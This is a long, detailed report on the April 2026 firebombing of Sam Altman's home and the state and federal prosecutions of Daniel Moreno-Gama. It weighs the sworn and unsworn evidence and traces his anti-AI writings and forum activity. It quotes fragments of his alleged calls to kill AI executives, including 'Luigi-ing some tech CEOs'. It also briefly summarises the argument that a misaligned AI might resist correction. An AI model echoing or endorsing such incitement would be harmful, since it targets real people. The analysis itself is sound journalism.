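# The arrest and prosecution of Daniel Moreno-Gama for the attack on Sam Altman's home

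## The attack, the flight and the arrest on 10 April 2026

Shortly after 3:30 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It started a small fire on a gate but injured no one. About an hour and a half later, San Francisco police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he threw the Molotov cocktail and had travelled to the city to kill Altman. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

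OpenAI develops AI systems, including the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman is its public face and one of the best-known people in the industry. Several members of OpenAI's board tried to remove him in late 2023, and in the week of the attack The New Yorker published an unflattering profile that included colleagues' accusations of dishonesty, as the San Francisco news site SFist (2026) noted in its first report of the fire.

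Moreno-Gama lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston. Diamond Ward, his public defender in the state case, told a judge in May that he had attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal history, according to the Courthouse News article *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. His parents said in a statement that he "has never been arrested before", Bloomberg Government reported in *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward attributes Moreno-Gama's conduct that night to an acute mental health crisis.

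California and the federal government are prosecuting Moreno-Gama in separate courts over the events of the same night. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins has charged him under state law with attempted murder, attempted arson and other felonies. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for Northern California, has charged him under federal law with trying to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered "firearm", a term that includes incendiary devices.

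### From complaint to trial

A federal case of this kind usually begins with a charging document called a criminal complaint, which an officer supports with a sworn statement, or affidavit. The judge who reads it has to find only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. A grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private, normally has to approve an indictment before a federal felony trial.

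California prosecutors also begin with a complaint. At the arraignment, a judge tells the defendant the charges and he enters a plea. At a later preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is enough to send the case to trial. Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April and entered his plea on 5 May. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to Rodríguez's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

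At trial, prosecutors must meet a higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the law presumes the defendant innocent until they do. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, states that a complaint "merely alleges that crimes have been committed". The office's captions on its surveillance stills, which state without qualification that Moreno-Gama is the man throwing the device, are also allegations.

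The fullest official account of the night is the affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), which FBI special agent Alexis Gabriella Villalobos signed on 13 April. Villalobos swore to it under penalty of perjury, which gives it more weight than a press release. However, Villalobos relied partly on reports from other officers and witnesses, and gives their words only "in sum and substance". Villalobos also states that the affidavit includes only the facts needed to show probable cause, so little can be inferred from what it omits.

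Surveillance cameras recorded the throw and the later scene at the office doors, and the affidavit includes still images of both. The evidence for the threat to kill people inside the office is weaker because it comes from what security staff told investigators, and the defence would expect to question those guards in person at a trial. Villalobos refers to Altman as "Victim-1" and OpenAI as "Company-1", but both have confirmed that they were the targets, according to Lozano and Oyekanmi in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

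### At the house

On the night before the attack, Moreno-Gama had a room at a hotel near Union Square, in the centre of San Francisco, according to police records summarised in SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). Villalobos states that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama came to two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in the Russian Hill district and threw a lit incendiary device at them. It set fire to the top of the second house's driveway gate, and he ran. Stills released by federal prosecutors show a figure walking up carrying the device, throwing it and leaving.

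Accounts differ slightly on where the device went. The Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) that surveillance images show it landing on top of a metal gate and starting a small fire. Altman wrote later that day that it had "bounced off the house". OpenAI's corporate security team told employees that it "landed nearby and extinguished", according to a message obtained by Wired and quoted by the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). By July, prosecutors were saying it was thrown "over a fence", according to Rodríguez's report on that month's hearing.

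One throw could have done all of this by hitting the top of the gate and continuing towards the building, but the sworn account places fire only on the gate. The difference has some bearing on the case because the District Attorney says Moreno-Gama was trying to kill the people inside, and a device that reached the wall of the house came closer to them. Ward, by contrast, told reporters that "there appears to be some damage to a gate", KTVU reported in *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*.

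It is also unclear how the fire went out. The message to OpenAI's staff reads as though the device burned out by itself, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that security personnel at the house put it out. At least one guard was there, since one of the two attempted murder counts concerns Altman and the other a guard at the residence.

It is less certain whether Altman himself was at home. Villalobos does not state where Altman was that night. The San Francisco District Attorney wrote in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) that the attacker chose an hour when his target "would be sleeping and most vulnerable", but this is a claim about what Moreno-Gama expected and does not establish where Altman was.

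Police came to the house at about 4:12 a.m. Pena quoted a recording of a dispatcher telling officers that "someone threw a Molotov cocktail slash sticky bomb" at the gate (*20-year-old arrested after throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home*, 2026). Police said the man had already left on foot. SFist reported that the department gave his description to every officer on duty, and Mission Local obtained a department-wide email containing a photograph of him.

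### At OpenAI's headquarters

Villalobos states that Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's offices in the Mission Bay district at about 5:00 a.m. Cameras there also recorded him. In the stills, he takes kerosene out of a backpack, carries a chair to the glass doors and hits them with it. In the last image, security staff approach him while he holds the kerosene. Villalobos describes him hitting the doors with the chair, though some news reports said he threw it at them.

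According to the guards, he said that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. A second dispatch recording partly supports their account. As Pena quoted it, the dispatcher told officers that a man was threatening to burn down the building and that "security sees subject holding a jug, claims there's kerosene in it". Police therefore heard about the threat of fire and his remark about the kerosene within minutes, before anyone was preparing a case. The recording as Pena quoted it contains nothing about killing. This is weak evidence that he never said it, because a dispatcher passes on only what officers need to respond, but prosecutors will need the guards' testimony to establish that he did.

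The San Francisco District Attorney wrote that Moreno-Gama tried to break into the headquarters and that security stopped him, and charged his actions there as attempted arson. Villalobos does not describe a fire at the headquarters or claim that Moreno-Gama got through the doors.

Police received the call about the offices at 5:07 a.m. The officers who came recognised the man as the suspect from the first scene and detained him, according to an Associated Press report that WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried that day. In its first public post, the department said that officers had detained him immediately and then "developed probable cause" to arrest him during the investigation, as ARY News reported in *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. Police may hold someone briefly on suspicion, but an arrest requires probable cause.

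Moreno-Gama appeared in the jail's records at about 1 p.m. Mission Local reported that the first record listed allegations of attempted murder, exploding a destructive device with intent to injure, arson, criminal threats and possession of an incendiary device. Police choose the allegations at that stage, and prosecutors then decide which charges to file. The District Attorney's office told reporters that it might not be clear until the following week whether the case would be local or federal. By Monday 13 April, there were both local and federal cases.

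### What police took from him

Officers recovered "incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter, and a document", Villalobos states in the affidavit. The plural "devices" suggests that Moreno-Gama allegedly still had more than one when police stopped him, but Villalobos does not say how many or describe them. Moreno-Gama apparently wrote the document, a three-part text opposing AI that news reports often call a manifesto.

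That list does not include a gun. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that he travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun and ammunition, but does not say that he carried them to either scene. SFist reported that two days after the attack, a hotel housekeeper found a firearm in a room registered to him. In the complaint, the federal charge of possessing an unregistered firearm is based on the incendiary devices, not that gun.

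### How video linked the two scenes

No officer saw the man at Altman's house, so investigators compared recordings from the house and the headquarters to connect the person who threw the device at 3:37 a.m. with the one arrested at 5 a.m. Villalobos sets a still from the house beside one from the headquarters and concludes that Moreno-Gama "appeared to be the offender" at both. Police could identify him in the headquarters footage because cameras had recorded him there minutes before his arrest. Identifying him at the house depends on the figure's resemblance to the man in that footage.

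The phrase "appeared to be" is cautious, and the affidavit describes only a comparison of appearance. Villalobos mentions no fingerprints, DNA or expert analysis of the face or gait. Such evidence may exist, since an affidavit of this kind only has to show probable cause.

Descriptions of the man's clothing differ. In the photograph that police emailed to officers, he wears a light-coloured hoodie and sweatpants and stands in front of a white SUV, holding what looks like a bottle, according to Mission Local. The Associated Press described the figure in the complaint's images of the house as wearing a dark hoodie and trousers, and the dispatcher at the second scene described a man in "all black clothing" with something light or silver. Infrared night cameras often make dark fabric look pale, which could explain the emailed picture, though this is a guess. A defence lawyer contesting identity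 would presumably ask about the difference.

The other evidence makes mistaken identity unlikely. When police arrested Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's offices, shortly after the attack on Altman's home, he was carrying incendiary devices and kerosene. He also had a document under his own name in which, Villalobos states, the author wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. His lawyers have focused on other issues in public. Ward has called the case "a property crime at best" and has spoken of what drove "Daniel's actions", which comes close to accepting that he was there. Because he has pleaded not guilty, the state must still prove that he was the man at the house, along with the rest of its case.

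### Why the reported times differ

The coverage includes at least five different times for the attack, mostly because reporters and officials gave the times of different events.

| Time given | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 3:30 a.m. | San Francisco District Attorney | The throw, probably rounded |
| 3:37 a.m. | Villalobos | The throw |
| 3:45 a.m. | Altman, and OpenAI's security team | The throw |
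| About 4 a.m. | Associated Press | The throw, in reports from 13 April |
| 4:12 a.m. | SFist and Mission Local | The police call to the house |

The time of 3:37 is the best available. It comes from a sworn statement by Villalobos, who had access to the surveillance video, and it is too exact to be a rounded estimate. However, Villalobos writes "approximately" and does not say that the time came from the camera's clock. The District Attorney's 3:30 and Altman's 3:45 are within eight minutes of it.

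The later times given for the attack seem to come from the police response. The Associated Press first reported that officers went to the house shortly after 4 a.m. because someone had thrown a device. Three days later, it reported that the device itself was thrown at about 4. Reuters, in *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026), summarised the police department's post on X as saying that the device was thrown at 4:12, which is when police were dealing with the call.

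The same confusion led many outlets to describe the gap between the two scenes as "less than an hour". The two police calls, at 4:12 and 5:07, were 55 minutes apart, but by Villalobos's times about 83 minutes passed between the throw and the arrival at OpenAI.

These times leave about 35 minutes between the throw and the police response at the house, which neither Villalobos nor the District Attorney explains. The guards may have dealt with the fire and looked at the recordings before anyone called, or the call may have come earlier and the logged time may refer to something else. Mission Local places the arrest "a couple hours" after police circulated the photograph, which cannot be right if officers first learned of the attack at 4:12 and reached the offices soon after 5.

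How he crossed the city is also unclear. Platformer reported in *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that he drove, citing the criminal complaint, but Villalobos does not mention any vehicle. Police said only that he left the house on foot. He may well have had a car nearby, since a prosecutor told the bail hearing in May that he had planned to rent one for the drive from Texas. He also had enough time to walk, since three miles takes about an hour on foot and he had longer than that.

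### The first public statements

The police department's first post on X referred to "an incident that occurred early this morning at a North Beach residence", as reproduced by the news aggregator Torre News. It reported an arrest and no injuries. North Beach adjoins Russian Hill, where most later accounts place the house. Police did not comment on a motive. Pena reported that people briefed on the investigation had told ABC News that investigators were still considering a mental health incident, a disgruntled employee or former employee, and domestic terrorism. The police department's arson and special investigations units led the inquiry, and the FBI said it was working with them.

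OpenAI confirmed the same day that the house was Altman's. A spokesperson wrote that early that morning "someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home" and "also made threats ...". The spokesperson thanked the police for their speed and said that the company was helping the investigation and saw no immediate threat to its offices.

OpenAI's second, more political statement came on Monday 13 April, after prosecutors had announced charges. A spokesperson said the company welcomed "a good faith debate" about AI, but "there is no place in our democracy for violence against anyone", regardless of which laboratory they work for or which side they take. Gold quoted the statement in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* (2026).

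Altman published a long post on his blog on Friday afternoon, beginning with a photograph of his husband and their small child. He wrote that he normally kept his family private but hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house". He said the attack happened at 3:45 and that no one was hurt.

Altman also wrote in the post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that the industry had to get safety right. He apologised to people he had hurt, called himself "a flawed person", and said he had handled the conflict with OpenAI's previous board badly. He defended his refusal to give Elon Musk the control over OpenAI that Musk had wanted, a dispute then heading to trial. He asked people to calm "the rhetoric and tactics" and to aim for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". TheWrap printed long extracts in *Sam Altman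 Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. Platformer, in its column on the post, asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place.

Altman also loosely connected the attack with the New Yorker profile. Someone had told him the day before that an "incendiary article" about him, at a time of great anxiety about AI, had made things more dangerous for him. He wrote that he had brushed the warning aside and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He did not say that the article had caused the attack, and the prosecution's account makes that unlikely. Heather Trevisan, the assistant district attorney, told the bail hearing that Moreno-Gama "planned for weeks", Courthouse News reported. If she is right, he began planning before the article appeared, since it came out only a few days before the attack.

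## The document he carried and his earlier writing

The three-part document that police say they took from Moreno-Gama is the main evidence of his motive. Lawyers on both sides are likely to use it in arguing whether he intended to kill, whether he had a terrorist purpose, and what his mental state was. District Attorney Jenkins told reporters on 13 April that the document could be called a manifesto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

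### "Your Last Warning"

The first part is titled "Your Last Warning", followed by Moreno-Gama's name. Villalobos states that Moreno-Gama wrote in it that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. The phrase covers two outcomes, which suggests that he wrote it before he knew the result and expected people to read it afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, according to the complaint, he wrote of "planning to kill Altman", but Villalobos quotes no statement about a plan.

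"If I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote in another sentence Villalobos quotes, then he must "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. On this account, he meant the attack partly as proof of his sincerity. The sentence begins with "Also", so he had probably just given at least one other reason. Villalobos does not quote that reason or the appeal to others.

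The same part contains a list of names and addresses. Villalobos describes the people on it as "apparent" board members and chief executives of AI companies, and investors. The affidavit does not establish that the addresses were correct. Even so, the list makes the sentence about others much more serious, because a reader who accepted the call to kill would have had names and addresses to start from.

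### The second and third parts

The second part is called "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Villalobos quotes only the title and says that Moreno-Gama discussed "the purported risk AI poses to humanity". Moreno-Gama's reasoning in this part is therefore unknown, and his earlier posts are the best guide to it.

The third part is a letter addressed to Altman "if you make it". "If by some miracle you live", Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote, he would take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". The quotation ends there, so it is unclear what he wanted Altman to do, though presumably he meant that Altman should stop building AI. The words "by some miracle" imply that the writer expected Altman to die, which is hard to reconcile with a wish only to frighten him or damage his property. The religious language could reflect sincere belief, illness or a taste for drama.

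### The email to his former college

Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed "a similar version" of the document on 10 April to people at his former college in Texas, according to Villalobos. IBTimes UK identified the college as Lone Star College. The email strengthens the evidence that he wrote the document and suggests that he wanted people to read it whatever happened to him that night.

Villalobos does not say when the email was sent. If Moreno-Gama sent it before 3:37 a.m., he announced the attack in advance to people who were probably asleep. If he sent it afterwards, he did so in the little over an hour before police arrested him, and he was still describing the act as a killing or an attempted killing once it was over. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote that law enforcement "later learned" of the email, so it does not seem to have played any part in the arrest. It is also unclear how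 the two versions differ, including whether the emailed one contained the list of addresses.

### What prosecutors added in their own words

The press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office goes further than the affidavit in several places, although the office presents it as a description of the complaint. The office wrote that Moreno-Gama "requested others to join his movement". Villalobos quotes no such request and does not mention a movement, so "movement" may be Moreno-Gama's word or the office's. The office also wrote that he advocated killing chief executives of AI companies and their investors. In the sentence Villalobos quotes, Moreno-Gama does not say whom others should kill, though the list of names makes the office's reading natural.

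The office's third addition is a purpose for the journey: it wrote that, according to the complaint, Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco "in order to kill" Altman. Villalobos states only that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to California, and leaves the reader to infer why. Words quoted from the document deserve more weight than the prosecutors' paraphrases, because a paraphrase by one side in a criminal case is partly an argument. The prosecutors had probably read the whole document, though, and their paraphrases may be accurate.

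The document's full text does not appear to be public. Villalobos quotes fewer than a hundred words of it, including the titles, and press accounts rely heavily on the same few phrases. Prosecutors have a good reason to withhold the list, because publishing it would expose the people on it. They could release the rest with the addresses removed, or introduce it as evidence at a hearing.

### The argument about extinction

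The fear in the document's second title is common among people who work on AI safety. They point out that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost all mental work. Engineers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour rule by rule, so they cannot reliably tell what goals a system has acquired. A system with the wrong goals and greater abilities than ours might resist correction and take control of resources that people need to live.

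Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Moreno-Gama recommended the book to his Instagram followers about four months before the attack, according to Dee's essay on the violence, *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*.

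Milder versions of the argument have wide support. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement, quoted by Brookings, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman was among them. Other experts reject the argument or see the main danger elsewhere. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) notes that many people find it implausible that an AI would escape human control. He thinks the greater danger is the power such systems would confer, and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies.

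The argument is about how large the risk is, and a person can accept all of it without concluding that private violence would help. Yudkowsky did call in *Time* magazine for states to use force if necessary to stop dangerous AI development. The forum post *You can't trust violence* defends that as the legitimate use of government power and contrasts it with attacks by individuals, which it says people worried about extinction have "solidly opposed".

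### The Substack posts

An account in Moreno-Gama's name published six long posts on Substack, a newsletter platform, between January and March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The best known is "A Eulogy for Man". In the extracts The Decoder printed, the author argues from history that less advanced civilisations often suffer conquest and genocide when they meet more advanced ones. He blames "a few insecure men at the top" for choosing to build AI anyway, and asks whether everyone else should lie back and let it happen.

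He answers with two figures: the Martyr, who dies for an idea, and the Warrior, who is ready both to die and to kill for his ideas. He asks readers to "follow the spirit of these archetypes" on behalf of people who cannot defend themselves, and ends by hoping to meet them again "in a different life".

These passages express admiration for people who kill for a cause, and the closing line reads like a farewell. But the extracts name no target and propose no crime, and the Warrior they describe fights in wars. A reader in March could reasonably have taken the post for overheated rhetoric, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than it may look after the attack.

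Moreno-Gama also called the development of AI "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, and wrote that failing to address the threat was "akin to suicide", according to The Daily Wire. Dee writes that he portrayed AI executives as psychopaths who were gambling with his readers' futures and their children's lives. AI may not have been his only subject, since the podcast It Could Happen Here describes the Substack as also promoting "IQ nationalism".

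As of April, investigators had not publicly confirmed that the account was his. When a reporter asked about it on 13 April, Matt Cobo of the FBI's San Francisco office said investigators still had work to do on that material, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Villalobos does not mention the account in the affidavit. Anyone can open an account under another person's name, but these posts appeared before he was publicly known, and their subject matches both the document and an interview he gave in January.

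### PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had also posted in the online forums of two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development through petitions, lobbying and lawful protest. Stop AI is smaller and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that she expelled them because they wanted to break the law.

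According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), Moreno-Gama joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators judged one ambiguous and warned him. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder reported that a moderator told him calls for violence would lead to a ban, so this was probably the message that led to the warning. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

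The groups' critics and PauseAI disagree about how involved Moreno-Gama was. The investor Garry Tan called him a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, and Dee described him as an active member of the server. PauseAI replied that he held no role, joined no campaign, attended no event and received no support. Elmore added that the server was separate from the channels her American group uses for organising, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". Anyone could join the server, and he posted 34 messages in two years, fewer than two a month, so "active member" overstates his involvement. But he stayed for a long time, and PauseAI's moderators had noticed him four months before the attack.

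PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but the group stopped when it realised that investigators might need them. Lozano and Oyekanmi reported that Discord separately banned him from the whole platform for "off-platform behavior".

His contact with Stop AI seems to have been shorter. The group said he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After receiving a firm yes, he stopped posting there, several months before the attack. Goldman reported this from the group's post on X, and journalists who saw the question at the time confirm he asked it.

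In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of the group in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been non-violent. *You can't trust violence* describes its author personally phoning AI companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner. No source connects Kirchner with Moreno-Gama, but Stop AI's rule against violence did not prevent alarm about one of its founders.

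### The January interview

Moreno-Gama's question about violence led to the fullest record of his views before the attack. Reporters for *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, saw the question on Stop AI's server and messaged him privately to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview, the podcast's publisher. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. The Wall Street Journal reviewed screenshots of the messages, according to *Altman attack suspect referenced Luigi Mangione as copycat fears grow* (Dorgan, 2026).

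Andy Mills, Longview's editor in chief, interviewed Moreno-Gama, then 19, remotely in late January. Moreno-Gama said that the arguments of Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy were "what really got me into it". He said he had found that their opponents mostly lacked good answers, and this began to worry him. He told Mills that superhuman AI would probably end the human race, and that people would unite to stop it if they knew what he knew.

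He was more guarded about violence. When Mills asked whether people should prevent extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and replied "no comment". When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". He said he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that many people had been able to excuse it. He also doubted that many people would act on such feelings towards AI's creators.

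In his answer about Altman, he objected that a killing would not be useful but raised no moral objection. "One person" could mean one victim or one attacker. Under either reading, the document looks like a response to the problem he had raised, since it allegedly contained more targets and a call for more people to act. This inference rests on a short exchange, and a 19-year-old talking to a journalist may not have had a settled view. Mills thought him "earnest" and "cogent", a layman's impression that may be relevant to the dispute over his mental health.

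### Responses from AI-risk groups and their critics

PauseAI condemned the attack and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". In a later essay, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it called such attacks "morally wrong" and contrary to its aims. PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose head, Anthony Aguirre, said on the day of the attack that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Longview reported that Yudkowsky also condemned the attack.

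The document conflicts with rules these groups had set for themselves. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids threats, including threats made by sharing someone's private information, and Moreno-Gama's document allegedly contained home addresses and a call to kill. Stop AI accepts some lawbreaking, but one of its organisers wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that it would "refuse to work with any activist who has other plans" than peaceful ones.

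Critics reply that a rule against violence is not enough when the same people predict that everyone will die. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers" without an explicit call for violence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also blamed their rhetoric. Others pointed out that AI executives had issued similar warnings.

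Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements give frightened people an alternative to acting alone. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said that it was inappropriate to blame the AI safety community, but that the community has to work actively against radicalisation because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

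Moreno-Gama's statements support part of the critics' case. He credited well-known AI safety advocates with persuading him of the danger months before his arrest, when he had no legal reason to shift responsibility. The evidence that they led him towards violence is much weaker. Both forums rebuffed him when he raised, or seemed to raise, the subject of violence, and the one attacker he is known to have cited, Mangione, had nothing to do with AI. Dee's description of Moreno-Gama's writing as "Yudkowsky with every caveat deleted" fits this record fairly well, because he repeated Yudkowsky's prediction without the insistence on peaceful politics.

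### The defence's description of him

After Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May, his public defender, Ward, called him "kind" and "hard-working" and said he had "been publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI on humanity", the Associated Press (2026) reported. She attributed his conduct to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm".

The word "publicly" partly supports this description. He spent two years in the forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns peacefully. PauseAI had good reason to distance itself from him, but it found no explicit call to violence in his messages there. In public he mostly warned that AI would kill everyone, which is legal and common.

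His private message about "Luigi-ing" executives is harder to reconcile with it, and the document he carried is harder still. If the affidavit quotes him accurately, he wrote of killing Altman and of urging others to kill. The defence could argue that illness had changed him by April and that the document does not represent his earlier views. The private message complicates that argument because he sent it more than two months before the attack, though it could also have been a dark joke or an early sign of the crisis. Rodríguez reported that in July Ward accused the District Attorney of a "false narrative and oversimplification of the facts" and said the fuller story would emerge at the preliminary hearing or later.

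## What investigators say about planning and targets

At a press conference on 13 April, Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said of the attack, "This was not spontaneous. This was planned, targeted and extremely serious" (Associated Press). He also stressed that Moreno-Gama had crossed state lines, according to Fox News (2026). In a written statement, Cobo described "a deeply concerning escalation from intent to action". District Attorney Jenkins called the attack "willful, deliberate and premeditated".

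The public evidence supports Cobo on both main points. Moreno-Gama's reported movements and what he was carrying suggest at least several days of preparation, and the two places he allegedly attacked were Altman's home and company. There is less evidence that he planned for weeks, and very little that he had an accomplice or took any step against another executive.

### Sworn evidence and public statements

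The affidavit contains little about preparation. Villalobos gives no dates for the journey from Texas and does not mention a hotel, a gun, an accomplice or a period of planning. Most of what the public knows about the preparations comes from press releases, a prosecutor's argument in court, and police records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained.

| Claim | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
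| Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to California | Villalobos | Sworn affidavit |
| He had incendiary devices, kerosene and a list of names and addresses when police arrested him | Villalobos | Sworn affidavit |
| He made the journey in order to kill Altman | U.S. Attorney's Office | Press release |
| The attack was "planned, targeted" | Cobo | Press conference |
| He brought a knife, a gun and ammunition from Texas | San Francisco District Attorney | Press release |
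| He planned for weeks | Trevisan, the assistant district attorney | Argument at a bail hearing |
| He spent a night in Redding, and a woman called his San Francisco hotel | San Francisco police | Records obtained by the Chronicle and summarised by SFist |

Some of the unsworn claims are weaker than others. The District Attorney's release attributes its account to "court documents", so some of it may rest on a police officer's sworn statement in the state file. A prosecutor's statements to a judge are not evidence, but Trevisan had presumably read the file and has a professional duty not to mislead the court. The statements of 13 April were also made early, as US Attorney Missakian said that day that "we are only at the beginning of this investigation".

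### The journey and the kerosene

According to the police records, Moreno-Gama checked into the hotel near Union Square on 6 April. He left on 8 April, spent that night at a hotel in Redding, more than 200 miles north, and checked back into the San Francisco hotel on 9 April. The attack took place early the next morning.

Trevisan said Moreno-Gama had planned to drive from Houston. The trip is about 1,900 miles and takes at least two very long days, so if he did drive, he probably left home by 4 April. The New Yorker published its profile of Altman on 6 April, the day Moreno-Gama checked in, so he had almost certainly set out before he could have read it.

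Investigators have not said publicly how he spent his first two days in San Francisco. He may have been looking for Altman's house and offices, since Trevisan said Moreno-Gama had planned to find them. His night in Redding is harder to explain, and SFist reported that the authorities had not said why he went there or what he did. He could have had an errand or met someone, or he could have given up on the attack and then changed his mind. In that last case, prosecutors could argue that he had time to reflect and chose to come back, while the defence could present a long detour with no obvious purpose as confused behaviour.

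The kerosene is better evidence of preparation. The District Attorney alleges that Moreno-Gama acquired "multiple containers" of it, and he still had a large jug when he reached OpenAI's headquarters. KTVU's *FBI raids home connected to suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail attack* quotes Luke Marin, a deputy chief in the San Francisco police, as saying officers found him there with "additional incendiary devices, flammable liquid and a lighter". Moreno-Gama had therefore allegedly prepared more than he used at the house, which suggests that he already intended to go to a second place. Officials have not said when or where he bought the kerosene.

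### The gun in the hotel room

On 12 April, two days after the attack, a housekeeper at the San Francisco hotel found a firearm in a room registered to Moreno-Gama, and police returned to the hotel, according to SFist's summary of the records. The next day the District Attorney alleged that he had travelled from Texas with a gun. She probably meant the same weapon, although her office did not say so. Officials have not said what kind of gun it was or where he got it.

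Trevisan said Moreno-Gama had planned "to get a gun, to get ammunition", which implies that he acquired the gun for the trip. Villalobos states that federal officials found no firearms or explosives registered to him in the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record. That does not show whether he owned the gun lawfully, because the record covers only a few categories of weapon, such as machine guns and destructive devices, not ordinary pistols and rifles.

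Bringing a gun across the country would suggest that Moreno-Gama was prepared to hurt someone by means other than fire. But the place where the housekeeper found the gun fits poorly with part of the prosecution's account. According to Courthouse News, Trevisan told the judge that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill the people in the house "or to flush them out and kill them when they left". To kill them as they left, he would have had to wait at the scene with a weapon. Villalobos states that he fled after throwing the device, and the affidavit lists neither a gun nor a knife among the items police took from him.

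Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that Moreno-Gama took the gun to Altman's house and then left it at the hotel on his way to OpenAI. He could have, because the hotel is roughly between the two and he had enough time to stop there. But without evidence that he did, the claim that he planned to ambush people as they came out looks like speculation. The simpler claim, that he hoped the fire itself would kill them, does not depend on the gun.

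### The claim of weeks of planning

Trevisan said Moreno-Gama "planned for weeks", but the police records cover only the five days from 6 to 10 April, and adding the drive from Texas brings the total to about a week. Renting a car and acquiring a gun and ammunition could easily have taken longer, and a receipt or booking would show when he began. Trevisan gave no dates for any of these steps in the remarks Courthouse News reported.

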